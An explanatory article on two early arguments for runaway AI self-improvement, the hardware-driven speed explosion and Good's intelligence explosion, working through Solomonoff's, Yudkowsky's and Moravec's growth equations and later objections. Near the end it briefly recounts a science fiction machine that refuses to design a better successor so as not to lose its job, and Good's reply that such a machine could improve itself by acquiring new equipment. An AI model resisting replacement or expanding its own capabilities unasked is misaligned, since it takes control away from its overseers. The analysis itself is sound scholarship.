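# Speed explosion and intelligence explosion: two early arguments for runaway self-improvement in AI

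## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are two hypothetical processes by which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could accelerate far beyond anything in the history of technology, once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Irving John Good, the British statistician who named the intelligence explosion, reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a different reason to expect runaway progress in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his equations, artificial computer scientists help make computing cheaper, cheaper computing makes more of them affordable, and growth becomes infinite at a definite date. Many later writers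 used the word "singularity" for both ideas, but the two arguments have different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

The speed argument assumes that AI systems about as good at research as human engineers are designing computer chips. The systems run on chips themselves, so once they have designed a chip twice as fast, they can move onto it and think twice as fast, without becoming any cleverer. The next doubling would then take half as much calendar time as the first, and the one after it a quarter, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only a finite amount of time.

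For the intelligence argument, suppose instead that people build a machine that is better than every human at intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design a better machine than people could. Its successor can do the same, and so on. On this argument alone, each design could take any length of time, and each improvement could be smaller than the one before. To rule out shrinking improvements, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added a premise in *The Singularity*, the proportionality thesis.

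A speed explosion multiplies how fast an AI thinks, while an intelligence explosion multiplies how well it thinks. In chess, a player with ten times as much time as their opponent has the equivalent of a speed advantage, while a grandmaster playing a beginner with equal time has an advantage in intelligence.

### What doubles when computers improve

The speed argument starts from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he revised the period to two years. People have since used his name for almost any steady doubling in computing, and that looseness matters here, because at least three different quantities go by it:

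- Clock speed is the number of elementary steps that one processor takes in a second.
- Price per computation is what a fixed amount of calculation costs.
- The number of processors is how many of them a buyer or a laboratory can run at once.

Halving the price of a chip lets a customer buy twice as many for the same money, but it doesn't make each chip faster. Since the mid-2000s, the clock speeds of ordinary processors have stayed at a few gigahertz, while the number of cores on a chip has kept rising.

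Versions of the speed argument differ in which quantity they involve. In Chalmers's version, processing speed doubles every two years, while in Solomonoff's the price of computation halves every four years. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to the mailing list of a group of technology enthusiasts called the Extropians, wrote only of "computer power". Leitl (1996), in a reply under the same heading, denied that computer power was doubling at all, since memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can fetch its data) was hardly rising.

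The three quantities rest on a distinction between serial speed, which is how fast one chain of thought runs, and parallel capacity, which is how many chains run at once. If every line of a long proof depends on the line before, a faster processor will finish it sooner, but a second processor won't help. Searching a library for a phrase can be divided up, so ten thousand slow processors can each search a different shelf.

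Good recognized this distinction. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he estimated that their pulse rate would probably be about a million times the brain's. He still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", because the cerebral cortex has some five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, working in parallel. He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain must use part of its capacity for redundancy, so a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations. Solomonoff also regarded the brain as a very large parallel computer, and he thought large parallel machines were the cheapest way to match it.

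The speed argument depends on how hardware improves. If better hardware means more processors, there will be more artificial researchers, but each will think at the same speed as before. Chalmers calls this a "population explosion" in a footnote about Solomonoff's essay, which he credits with the speed explosion. That credit is a little generous, because Solomonoff's equations include the size of the community of computer scientists and the computing power a dollar buys, but no separate term for how fast each scientist thinks. He pictures the transition as ten thousand duplicates of a machine with roughly human ability.

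### Subjective time

Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking is done in it. A mind that runs ten times faster than a human mind experiences ten subjective years in each calendar year, so a problem that would take a human engineer ten years of thought would take it one year.

Yudkowsky's message depends on this idea. It opens with the premise that computer power doubles every two years, and the next line repeats the premise with "subjective" added before "years". He called the result "recursive Moore's law". The added word is essential to the argument because it changes a claim about calendar time into a claim about effort. On this version, a doubling takes two years of researchers' thinking, however little calendar time that thinking occupies. We cannot tell from the historical record whether the claim is right, because all the researchers in it thought at human speed, so two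 calendar years were also two subjective years.

The choice of clock also affects who would notice an explosion. A contributor to the Extropians' list noted in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that if everybody thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress may be ten times faster by the clock but no faster in subjective time. On that view, the people (or machines) inside a speed explosion would see research continue at its usual pace, and only someone still living at the old speed would see it speed up.

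### Growth that continues and growth that ends at a date

Writers on this subject often say "exponential" when they mean faster growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. Its rate of growth is then proportional to its current size, or dx/dt = kx. The quantity can become enormous, but it is finite at every date.

If the proportional rate of growth rises in proportion to the quantity, then dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is a constant that depends on the starting value. As t approaches T, x grows without bound. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and Solomonoff called the date T the "infinity point". The table compares the two kinds of growth for quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

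| Years elapsed (t) | Exponential growth, 2^(t/2) | Finite-time growth, 4/(4 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 1,024 | undefined as a forecast |

The curves look almost the same for the first two years. After that, the doublings in the right-hand column take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years.

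A quantity that keeps doubling becomes infinite by a finite date only if the doubling periods shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. It is enough for each period to be a fixed fraction of the one before, as with the halving in the speed argument. If the periods are instead one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their sum grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date even though it eventually outgrows any exponential.

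Good's argument did not require any of this. In a note to an earlier essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Steep exponential growth would meet that definition.

### The texts and their dates

The main texts span a little over half a century, and several of their authors committed themselves to a year.

- 1958: Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, reported a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history; no date.
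- 1962: Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978.
- 1965: Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" and thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.
- 1985: Solomonoff's hardware costs put the infinity point about 51 years ahead, around 2036.
- 1993: the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.
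- 1996: Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" gave 2021, according to Chalmers.
- 2010: Chalmers thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades.
- 2012: Marcus Hutter, in "Can Intelligence Explode?", took up Chalmers's distinction between speed and intelligence; no date.

Good (1959) had already used the word "explosion" before the 1962 essay, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, for what happens once a good enough machine starts designing a better one. Von Neumann's "singularity", by contrast, concerned technology and the human way of life in general. Ulam's single sentence about it doesn't mention machines that design other machines, so it is a source of the vocabulary more than of either argument.

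Most of the dates come from extrapolating hardware trends, and Yudkowsky showed his calculation. Ten days after announcing his essay, he gave a shorter version that assumed doublings every eighteen months instead of every two years. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, put the requirements of the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, which leads to 2021. Adding three years for the runaway itself gives 2024, and he wrote "approximately 2025". The size of the gap was uncertain. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which some participants placed the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected a shortfall of up to ten orders of magnitude. At one doubling every two years, the first estimate means a wait of about 20 years and the second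 about 66.

Besides hardware, Solomonoff's forecast depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he regarded as the critical bottleneck. He allowed from one to fifty years for it, so the 2036 date assumes that the theory arrives on time. Chalmers objected to forecasting from hardware trends because he thought the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and hardware trends were a poor guide to when anybody would find them. He also noted that Yudkowsky had since marked his own essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its estimate or its argument from hardware trends. Good's dates of 1978 and 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Yudkowsky's dates of 2021 and 2025 passed without infinite computing power. Those failures count against the estimates of when human-level machines would arrive, but they are little evidence about what such machines would do next, which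 is the subject of the two arguments.

### How the distinction got its name

For most of this history nobody had separate names for the two arguments, and authors moved freely between them. In 1962 Good imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design one "far more economical and larger", which combines better design with lower cost and greater size. He added that the machines could link up and act as one, and that electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", so that intelligence and speed increase together. Elsewhere in the same essay he separated the two, calling a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and reserving "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than faster.

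An exchange on the Extropians' list in November 1996 shows that the two arguments are distinct. Yudkowsky had written that smarter beings are better able to invent still smarter ones. The economist Robin Hanson answered that the task might get harder so quickly that each step takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky met this objection to the intelligence argument by switching to the speed argument, based on doubling, and said that with recursive Moore's law one needs no "enhanced smartness" at all. Hanson (1996) opened a further reply with "Computer power does not equal smartness", which is in substance the distinction that was named fourteen years later. Someone on the list also drew it, in a draft form letter that numbered the doubling of computer power and "recursive intelligence amplification" separately.

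Chalmers called the hardware argument the "speed explosion", kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the other, and held that the two are "logically independent". For example, each machine in a series could be more intelligent than its designer even if every new design took a century, so that intelligence increased without anything speeding up. Conversely, a community of artificial engineers with ordinary human talent could think twice as fast after every chip they finished, without ever having an idea that was beyond a human engineer with enough time. But Chalmers thought that the two processes would reinforce each other if they occurred together.

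He also distinguished three senses of the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it is technological change so rapid that nobody can foresee its consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense, which he adopted, is Good's recursive mechanism, with or without any infinity. A singularity in his paper is therefore an intelligence explosion, and a pure speed explosion does not count as one.

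Other writers have divided the field differently. According to LessWrong's *Singularity* entry, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change (associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). None of these schools is based on Solomonoff's argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence explosion" for any chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it would include a speed explosion that made machines capable enough. Their list of earlier discussions accordingly includes both Good and Solomonoff.

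## The argument from cheaper and faster hardware

Solomonoff's version of the hardware argument is a pair of differential equations that include prices, and Yudkowsky's is a short series of doublings. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote a third version in 1999. In all three, better computers speed up the research that improves computers, and some quantity reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's last three milestones

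Solomonoff divided the future of AI into lettered milestones, with runaway growth happening among the last three. Milestone E is a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields its builders designed it for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and Milestone G is one with many times that capacity.

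He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would come close to matching them. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but training the next would cost little because its owners could copy the first one's memory. He expected that making the ten thousand copies would take not much more than ten years, partly because the price of each would halve about every four years, and partly because the artificial scientists would help build more of themselves.

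The second reason is the feedback on which the argument depends. Human scientists working alone halve the cost of computing every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once the artificial research community is as large as the human one, there will be twice as many researchers, and the cost will halve every two years.

### The equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, measured so that the human community alone counts as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI machines. Time, t, is in years. Solomonoff's two equations are:

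dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each unit of money buys. At t = 0 prices, a budget of R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in one year. In the second, the proportional growth of x depends on the number of researchers. The constant A comes from the historical record. If c stays at 1, x must double every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

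Solomonoff went straight from these to a single equation for c, but the steps in between are short. The second equation can also take the form dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first equation by this one removes time:

dc/dx = Rx/(Acx) = R/(Ac)

So Ac dc = R dx. Integrating both sides from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1), which rearranges to Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. And Rx is dc/dt, so:

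dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

If R = 0, the right-hand side is zero when c = 1, and the community stays at its human size. Computing power per dollar still doubles every four years, so the result is an ordinary Moore's law. With any positive R, c starts to rise. Once c exceeds 1, the first term is also positive and grows with the square of c. When c is large, the equation is almost exactly dc/dt = (A/2)c², and a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square becomes infinite in a finite time.

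The date, T, is the integral of dc/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity, which is finite because the integrand shrinks like 1/c². If b = 2R/A − 1 is positive, then T = 2 arctan(√b)/(A√b). If b is negative, which happens when R is below about 0.087, a similar formula with a logarithm applies. Solomonoff gave T for three budgets.

| R | Time to buy a second community at starting prices | Solomonoff's T (years) | T by direct integration (years) |
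| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His values are all five to seven weeks late, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference. He didn't explain how he calculated them. He may have used a numerical solution with coarse time steps, which lags behind a curve that bends upwards.

In this model, the date of the infinity point depends surprisingly little on spending. Spending a hundred times as much brings it forward only from about 21 years away to about four and a half. Below the smaller of these two budgets, each further tenfold cut in spending adds about 13 years, the time a buyer must wait for hardware to become ten times cheaper at the old rate.

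### Dollars and dates

Solomonoff guessed that in 1985, hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. Over forty years the price would halve ten times, falling by a factor of 1,024, which he rounded to 1,000. The same machines would therefore cost 100 million dollars in about 2025, which he set as t = 0. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would buy a tenth of a community per year at starting prices, which is the case R = 0.1, with about 11 years to go.

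He did not give the path between those two dates, but it follows from his equations.

| Years after t = 0 | Research community (c) | Computing power per dollar (x) | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 8.1 | 4 | 14 | 1 year |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | zero |

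Milestone F corresponds to the second row, where machines have doubled the community. Solomonoff did not expect anybody to reach the last row. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near the infinity point. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, which he called Milestone G. To illustrate this, he listed things science had introduced over the previous hundred years, including relativity, automobiles, quantum mechanics, fission power and lasers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

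The prediction of a hundredfold community doesn't depend on the infinity. If the artificial scientists did no hardware research and the cost of computing kept halving every four years, the same ten million dollars a year would buy a community of that size in about 30 years. With the feedback from their research, it takes just under 11 years.

Solomonoff himself identified the weak point, which is that the equations require the cost of computing to keep falling exponentially for a given number of researchers. In the past, this had happened only because radically new technologies kept arriving: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integration. He saw several upcoming technologies that could sustain progress for "several more orders of magnitude", but admitted that beyond those, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

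That admission affects Milestone G as well as the infinity point. Computing power per dollar has to rise a thousandfold between 1985 and t = 0, and then to about 8,700 times its t = 0 level by the time the community has grown a hundredfold. The total increase is nearly seven orders of magnitude. It is debatable whether "several" can mean seven, but the hundredfold community probably depends on some technologies that nobody had discovered when he wrote.

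In a note added after the final corrections, he also allowed that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had guessed. If the price halved every four years, an error of that size would delay the events he predicted by 6 to 13 years. He expected a second error to cancel this one, because he now thought that one large machine would be more productive than many separate researchers.

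Grace Solomonoff (2026), in the memoir *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, describes the infinity point as an early version of the "singularity" that Ray Kurzweil later made popular. The comparison is fair if it refers to the mathematics. But in Ray Solomonoff's equations, the size of a research community and the computing power it can afford become infinite, and these are different from the intelligence or speed of any one machine.

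### More researchers or faster ones?

Solomonoff's equations describe what Chalmers called a population explosion much better than they describe the speed explosion for which he gave Solomonoff credit.

In dc/dt = Rx, a fall in prices affects only machines that have not yet been bought. A machine bought in the first year contributes as much to c in the fifth year as it did when it was new. In a speed explosion, by contrast, the existing researchers move onto the new chips and think faster.

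Another way to avoid the infinity point is to stop buying machines. If spending ends when the community has doubled, c stays at 2, the cost of computing halves every two years, and growth is exponential from then on. A speed explosion would continue unchanged if its researchers stopped adding to their number, because each round of research would still be shorter than the one before.

Solomonoff did define Milestones F and G as a single machine with a very large capacity, which could take the form of one very fast mind. He measured c by computing capacity, so strictly his equations leave open how that capacity is divided. But he spoke of duplicates when explaining how to reach Milestone F, and of the size of the artificial community when explaining why the halving time would fall. Chalmers is right that there is a loop, since the researchers improve the hardware they run on, but the loop produces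 more researchers.

Solomonoff's argument requires only that the price of computation fall, so it could still hold despite the stall in clock speeds that began in the mid-2000s. But it also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per year, which is a strong assumption about how well research divides among people or machines. It is easier to accept that researchers who think twice as fast make twice as much progress, at least for the part of research that consists of thinking.

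### Yudkowsky's series of doublings

Yudkowsky's argument is about speed. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996 as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay introduces that subject through hardware, starting with the doublings in speed. Laurel Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) quotes the opening lines, in which Yudkowsky states the premise three times, adding a little each time.

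1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Computing speed doubles every two years of work.
3. Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work.

The first line describes a trend that the historical record supports. The second attributes each doubling to two years of work by engineers. This is a plausible explanation of the trend, but it doesn't specify how many people do the work. The third line counts those years in subjective time. This goes beyond the record, which covers only researchers who thought at human speed.

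The series starts when AI systems reach human equivalence and take over the research. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run at double speed, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months and the fifth six weeks. To add up all the rounds, call the total S:

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Half of S is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is S without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. In the mailing-list version, Yudkowsky stated that computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. The total is always twice the length of the first round, so he got three years when he assumed doublings every eighteen months.

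After n rounds, the researchers are 2ⁿ times as fast as they were at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten rounds, they are about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half remains. After twenty rounds, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. They therefore have one minute for the twenty-first round, in which they must design the next generation of chips, get it manufactured and move onto it.

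In subjective time, each of the twenty rounds takes two years, so the researchers have done forty years of thinking by the time they are a million times as fast. It is normal for a technology to keep improving for that long. This is the most persuasive feature of the argument, because it assumes only that the researchers keep improving chips as fast, in subjective time, as human engineers did. But improving chips also depends on factories and laboratories, which don't speed up when the researchers do.

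There is also a continuous version, in which the researchers upgrade constantly. Let s be their speed relative to a human's, and let τ be subjective time. Measured by the researchers' own clock, growth is exponential:

ds/dτ = ks

With a doubling every two subjective years, k = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. Their clock runs s times as fast as the calendar, so dτ/dt = s. Multiplying the two gives:

ds/dt = ks²

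If s = 1 at t = 0, the solution is s = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/k, or about 2.9 years. This is earlier than the four years of the original series because the researchers speed up continuously instead of only at the end of each round.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued about these ideas on the Extropians' list in September 1998. Hanson quoted a longer passage of Yudkowsky's essay and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but objected that hardware doubling times had not shortened as the number of researchers grew. In the passage, Yudkowsky first argues that once there are human-equivalent computers, the planet's computing power is the number of humans plus the number of computers, and that humans are a negligible part of the total within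 ten years. He then has the computers do the research and introduces the shrinking rounds. His essay therefore also includes population growth, although the series itself assumes a fixed number of researchers.

### Computers already help to design computers

William Kitchen replied to Yudkowsky within a day or so of the original message. He accepted that speed alone would be enough to cause a singularity if the premise about subjective years held. But he doubted the premise, because computers were already contributing to their own improvement. Chip designers relied on compilers, simulators, thermal analysis and wire-routing programs, all of which ran faster on each new generation of hardware. The number of designers had also grown considerably over the previous few decades.

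If Kitchen was right, the historical doubling every two years resulted from a steadily growing research effort. A constant effort would have produced slower progress, and two subjective years would be too short an estimate for the later rounds. He expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing one, with a constant though perhaps shorter doubling time. In the debate between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan also described a loop in which each chip helps to design the next, and said he saw no reason why it should be explosive rather than merely exponential.

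This objection works against the figure of two, but it is weaker as evidence that the loop can never explode, because the tools of the 1990s did only part of the work. Even if a program does half of an engineer's job instantly, the engineer still spends as long as before on the other half, so the project goes at most twice as fast. An AI system that does the whole job would not have this limit. Progress with past design tools could therefore look exponential even if progress under full automation would not.

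### The argument as a "least case"

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky withdrew most of the literal claim. He wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate explosive growth and positive feedback, not to be a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers and the same doubling time.

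He still defended the passage as a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he believed would speed up progress. Once technology can improve the minds that produce it, the rate of progress depends on how far technology has already advanced, so he saw no reason to expect history to continue at a pace comfortable for humans. He expected something much more extreme than his series. He thought that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

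The series can't serve as a least case, because it leaves out factors that push in both directions. The three omissions Yudkowsky listed would speed it up, but it also leaves out the time it takes to build a factory and the possibility that each doubling is harder than the last, which would slow it down. The estimate of four years could therefore be too long or too short. Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends altogether.

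### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added a quantity he called world knowledge, W, between research and hardware. His first assumption is that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed and memory, V, by the same factor, so V = e^W. He scaled all the quantities to avoid constants, then considered three situations.

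- Humans do all the research at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.
- Computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, it follows that dV/dt = V², which is Yudkowsky's equation in other symbols. Its solution is V = −1/t, with t counted from a negative starting value up to zero, where V becomes infinite.
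- Humans keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec considered the last of these the most realistic. In it, AI systems take over the research gradually, whereas in Yudkowsky's series they take over suddenly on the day they reach human equivalence. Long before t = 0, the computers' contribution is tiny and V follows the usual exponential, and the growth does not change character on any particular day.

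The equation also implies that there would be little warning. When V = 1, computers contribute as much as humans, and V reaches infinity one doubling period of the old Moore's law later, which is two years if hardware used to double every two years. When computers contribute a tenth as much as humans, about seven years are left, and hardware is improving only about 10 per cent faster than it would with no help from computers.

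Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". It assumed independent innovations whose gains multiply, such as a sorting method that halves the work, a processor layout that does twice as much with the same number of gates, and a circuit technology that fits twice as many gates into the same space. But a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing body of knowledge takes computing power too. So he weakened the assumption, and found that the singularity remained even when V grew only as e to the square root of W, or to the fourth root. It disappeared when V was proportional to W, which gives exponential growth.

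In one of his intermediate cases, the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, W. Total computing power, V, is then W². With dW/dt = V + 1, the solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. If only the power or only the number grew, V would be proportional to W and there would be no singularity. So increases in speed and number can together produce a singularity even when neither would alone.

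Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this page, which he now found confusing, with a single family of equations:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10. As the exponent approaches 1, the infinity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. If x initially grows at a rate of one doubling every two years, it becomes infinite after 2.9 years with an exponent of 2, after 29 years with an exponent of 1.1, and after about 290 years with an exponent of 1.01.

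Moravec then looked for the exact boundary, using growth laws only slightly faster than exponential. If dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), then x grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. If dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)², then x becomes infinite at t = 1. Historical data cannot show whether hardware progress follows a law with an exponent of 1 or 1.01, so they cannot show whether there will literally be a singularity. But an infinity 290 years away would not affect forecasts for this century, so it is more useful to know how far above 1 the exponent is.

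### The assumptions side by side

The table compares Solomonoff's case of ten million dollars a year, Yudkowsky's series, and Moravec's 1999 equation for humans and computers together.

| Assumption | Solomonoff | Yudkowsky | Moravec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What better hardware provides | More artificial researchers | The same researchers, thinking faster | Faster computers with more memory |
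| Who does the research | Humans and machines | Machines only | Humans and machines |
| Work needed for each doubling | Four years' work by a community of the original size | Two subjective years | A fixed addition to knowledge |
| How progress responds | In proportion to the number of researchers | In proportion to their speed | In proportion to human effort plus computer speed |
| Spending on machines | Constant | Left out | Left out |
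| Time to infinity | 11 years after t = 0 | 4 years after human equivalence | One old doubling period after computers match the human contribution |

All three authors assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work, and the argument depends mostly on this assumption. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would use up all of the extra speed of Yudkowsky's researchers. They would spend two calendar years on every doubling, and growth would stay exponential forever.

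They also leave out every part of hardware development that is not research. Before anything can run on a new chip, engineers have to make masks, process wafers, test the results and sometimes build a new factory. In Solomonoff's model, the cost of computing halves every two weeks once the community has grown a hundredfold. To keep up that pace, factories would need to switch to a better product every two weeks, and hiring more or faster computer scientists would not by itself speed up wafer processing.

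## The argument from smarter designers

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument doesn't rely on chips getting faster or cheaper. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

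In the 1962 essay, Good had described how people might get that far. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that most of the difficulty came before human form, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times as much as the lizard, but one equivalent to the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Its builders would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a cheaper and larger machine. If they didn't teach it how it was built, even a very clever machine would have to rediscover what they already knew.

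He also considered how the plan could fail. Machines might only ever be good at work that needs a huge memory and little intelligence, such as retrieving information, or writing music that gifted people would find uninspired. He called this possible limit a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that it does not exist, though he gave no separate argument for this. If it did exist, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way to remove it. This ceiling would be below the level of a gifted person, so it would stop the process before it began. A limit far above human ability would still leave room for a long series of improvements.

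### From one better machine to a series

Good's premises imply that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An explosion also requires each machine to be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers supplied this missing step by considering who designed the first machine.

Suppose that human engineers have an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and that the best machine they can design scores 110. Once built, that machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design one that scores above 110. Say the best it can design scores 112. That machine is a better designer still, so it can design one that scores above 112, and the same reasoning applies to every later machine. This assumes that a more intelligent system is always a better designer. If that is true, the scores will keep rising, but they could go from 112 to 112.5 and then to 112.6, without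 ever reaching 113.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) doubted the premise, objecting that skill at a task is different from skill at getting better at it. A program that learns to recognize speech does not also learn how to improve its own learning algorithm, and human researchers had made every improvement to deep learning (training large neural networks on data) through hard work. People also find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general.

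This is a good reason not to assume that any impressive AI system will start an explosion. It is less effective against Good's argument, because his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including research on learning algorithms. Some of Walsh's evidence is also out of date. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions AI systems that have since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems.

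Walsh also saw no reason why runaway improvement should begin at the level of human intelligence. Chalmers's reasoning does give a reason, because people will design the first machine and it has to exceed their intelligence. But Walsh was right that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine, and that the machine would be clever enough to continue the series. Chalmers also recognized that the series might not start or continue, and called this a "failure of takeoff".

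Another difficulty is that thousands of people may help design one computer, so a machine could surpass any single engineer and still be worse at the job than all of them together. Good's idea of linking machines would help. He pointed out that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could exchange information so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

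*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) presents a more radical objection, a mathematical argument that no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The paper measures a machine's intelligence by how large an ordinal it can recognize. Ordinals are numbers that continue counting past infinity. If a designer knows the complete code of the machine it creates, and knows that this machine asserts only truths, it can describe an ordinal larger than any the machine recognizes, so the designer is more intelligent.

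The proof does not apply to two designers who each know only part of the code, so machines that collaborate might still produce something more intelligent than either of them. It also requires the designer to be certain that its creation is truthful. Good expected people to educate the first ultraintelligent machine by reinforcement, much as they would a child, and teachers do not become that certain of their pupils' truthfulness.

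### The part that hardware plays in Good's argument

Good did not separate better design from more equipment. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needed a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people could already produce human brains more easily. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for this estimate. If he was right, people could get from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one by spending more money, without a better designer.

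He gave a similar answer to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He wrote that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. But a machine that grows this way depends on its budget and the price of parts, as Solomonoff's research community does.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organize, like a business or a country that has grown too large. But he preferred a simpler explanation of why people are not more intelligent. The human head may already be about as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

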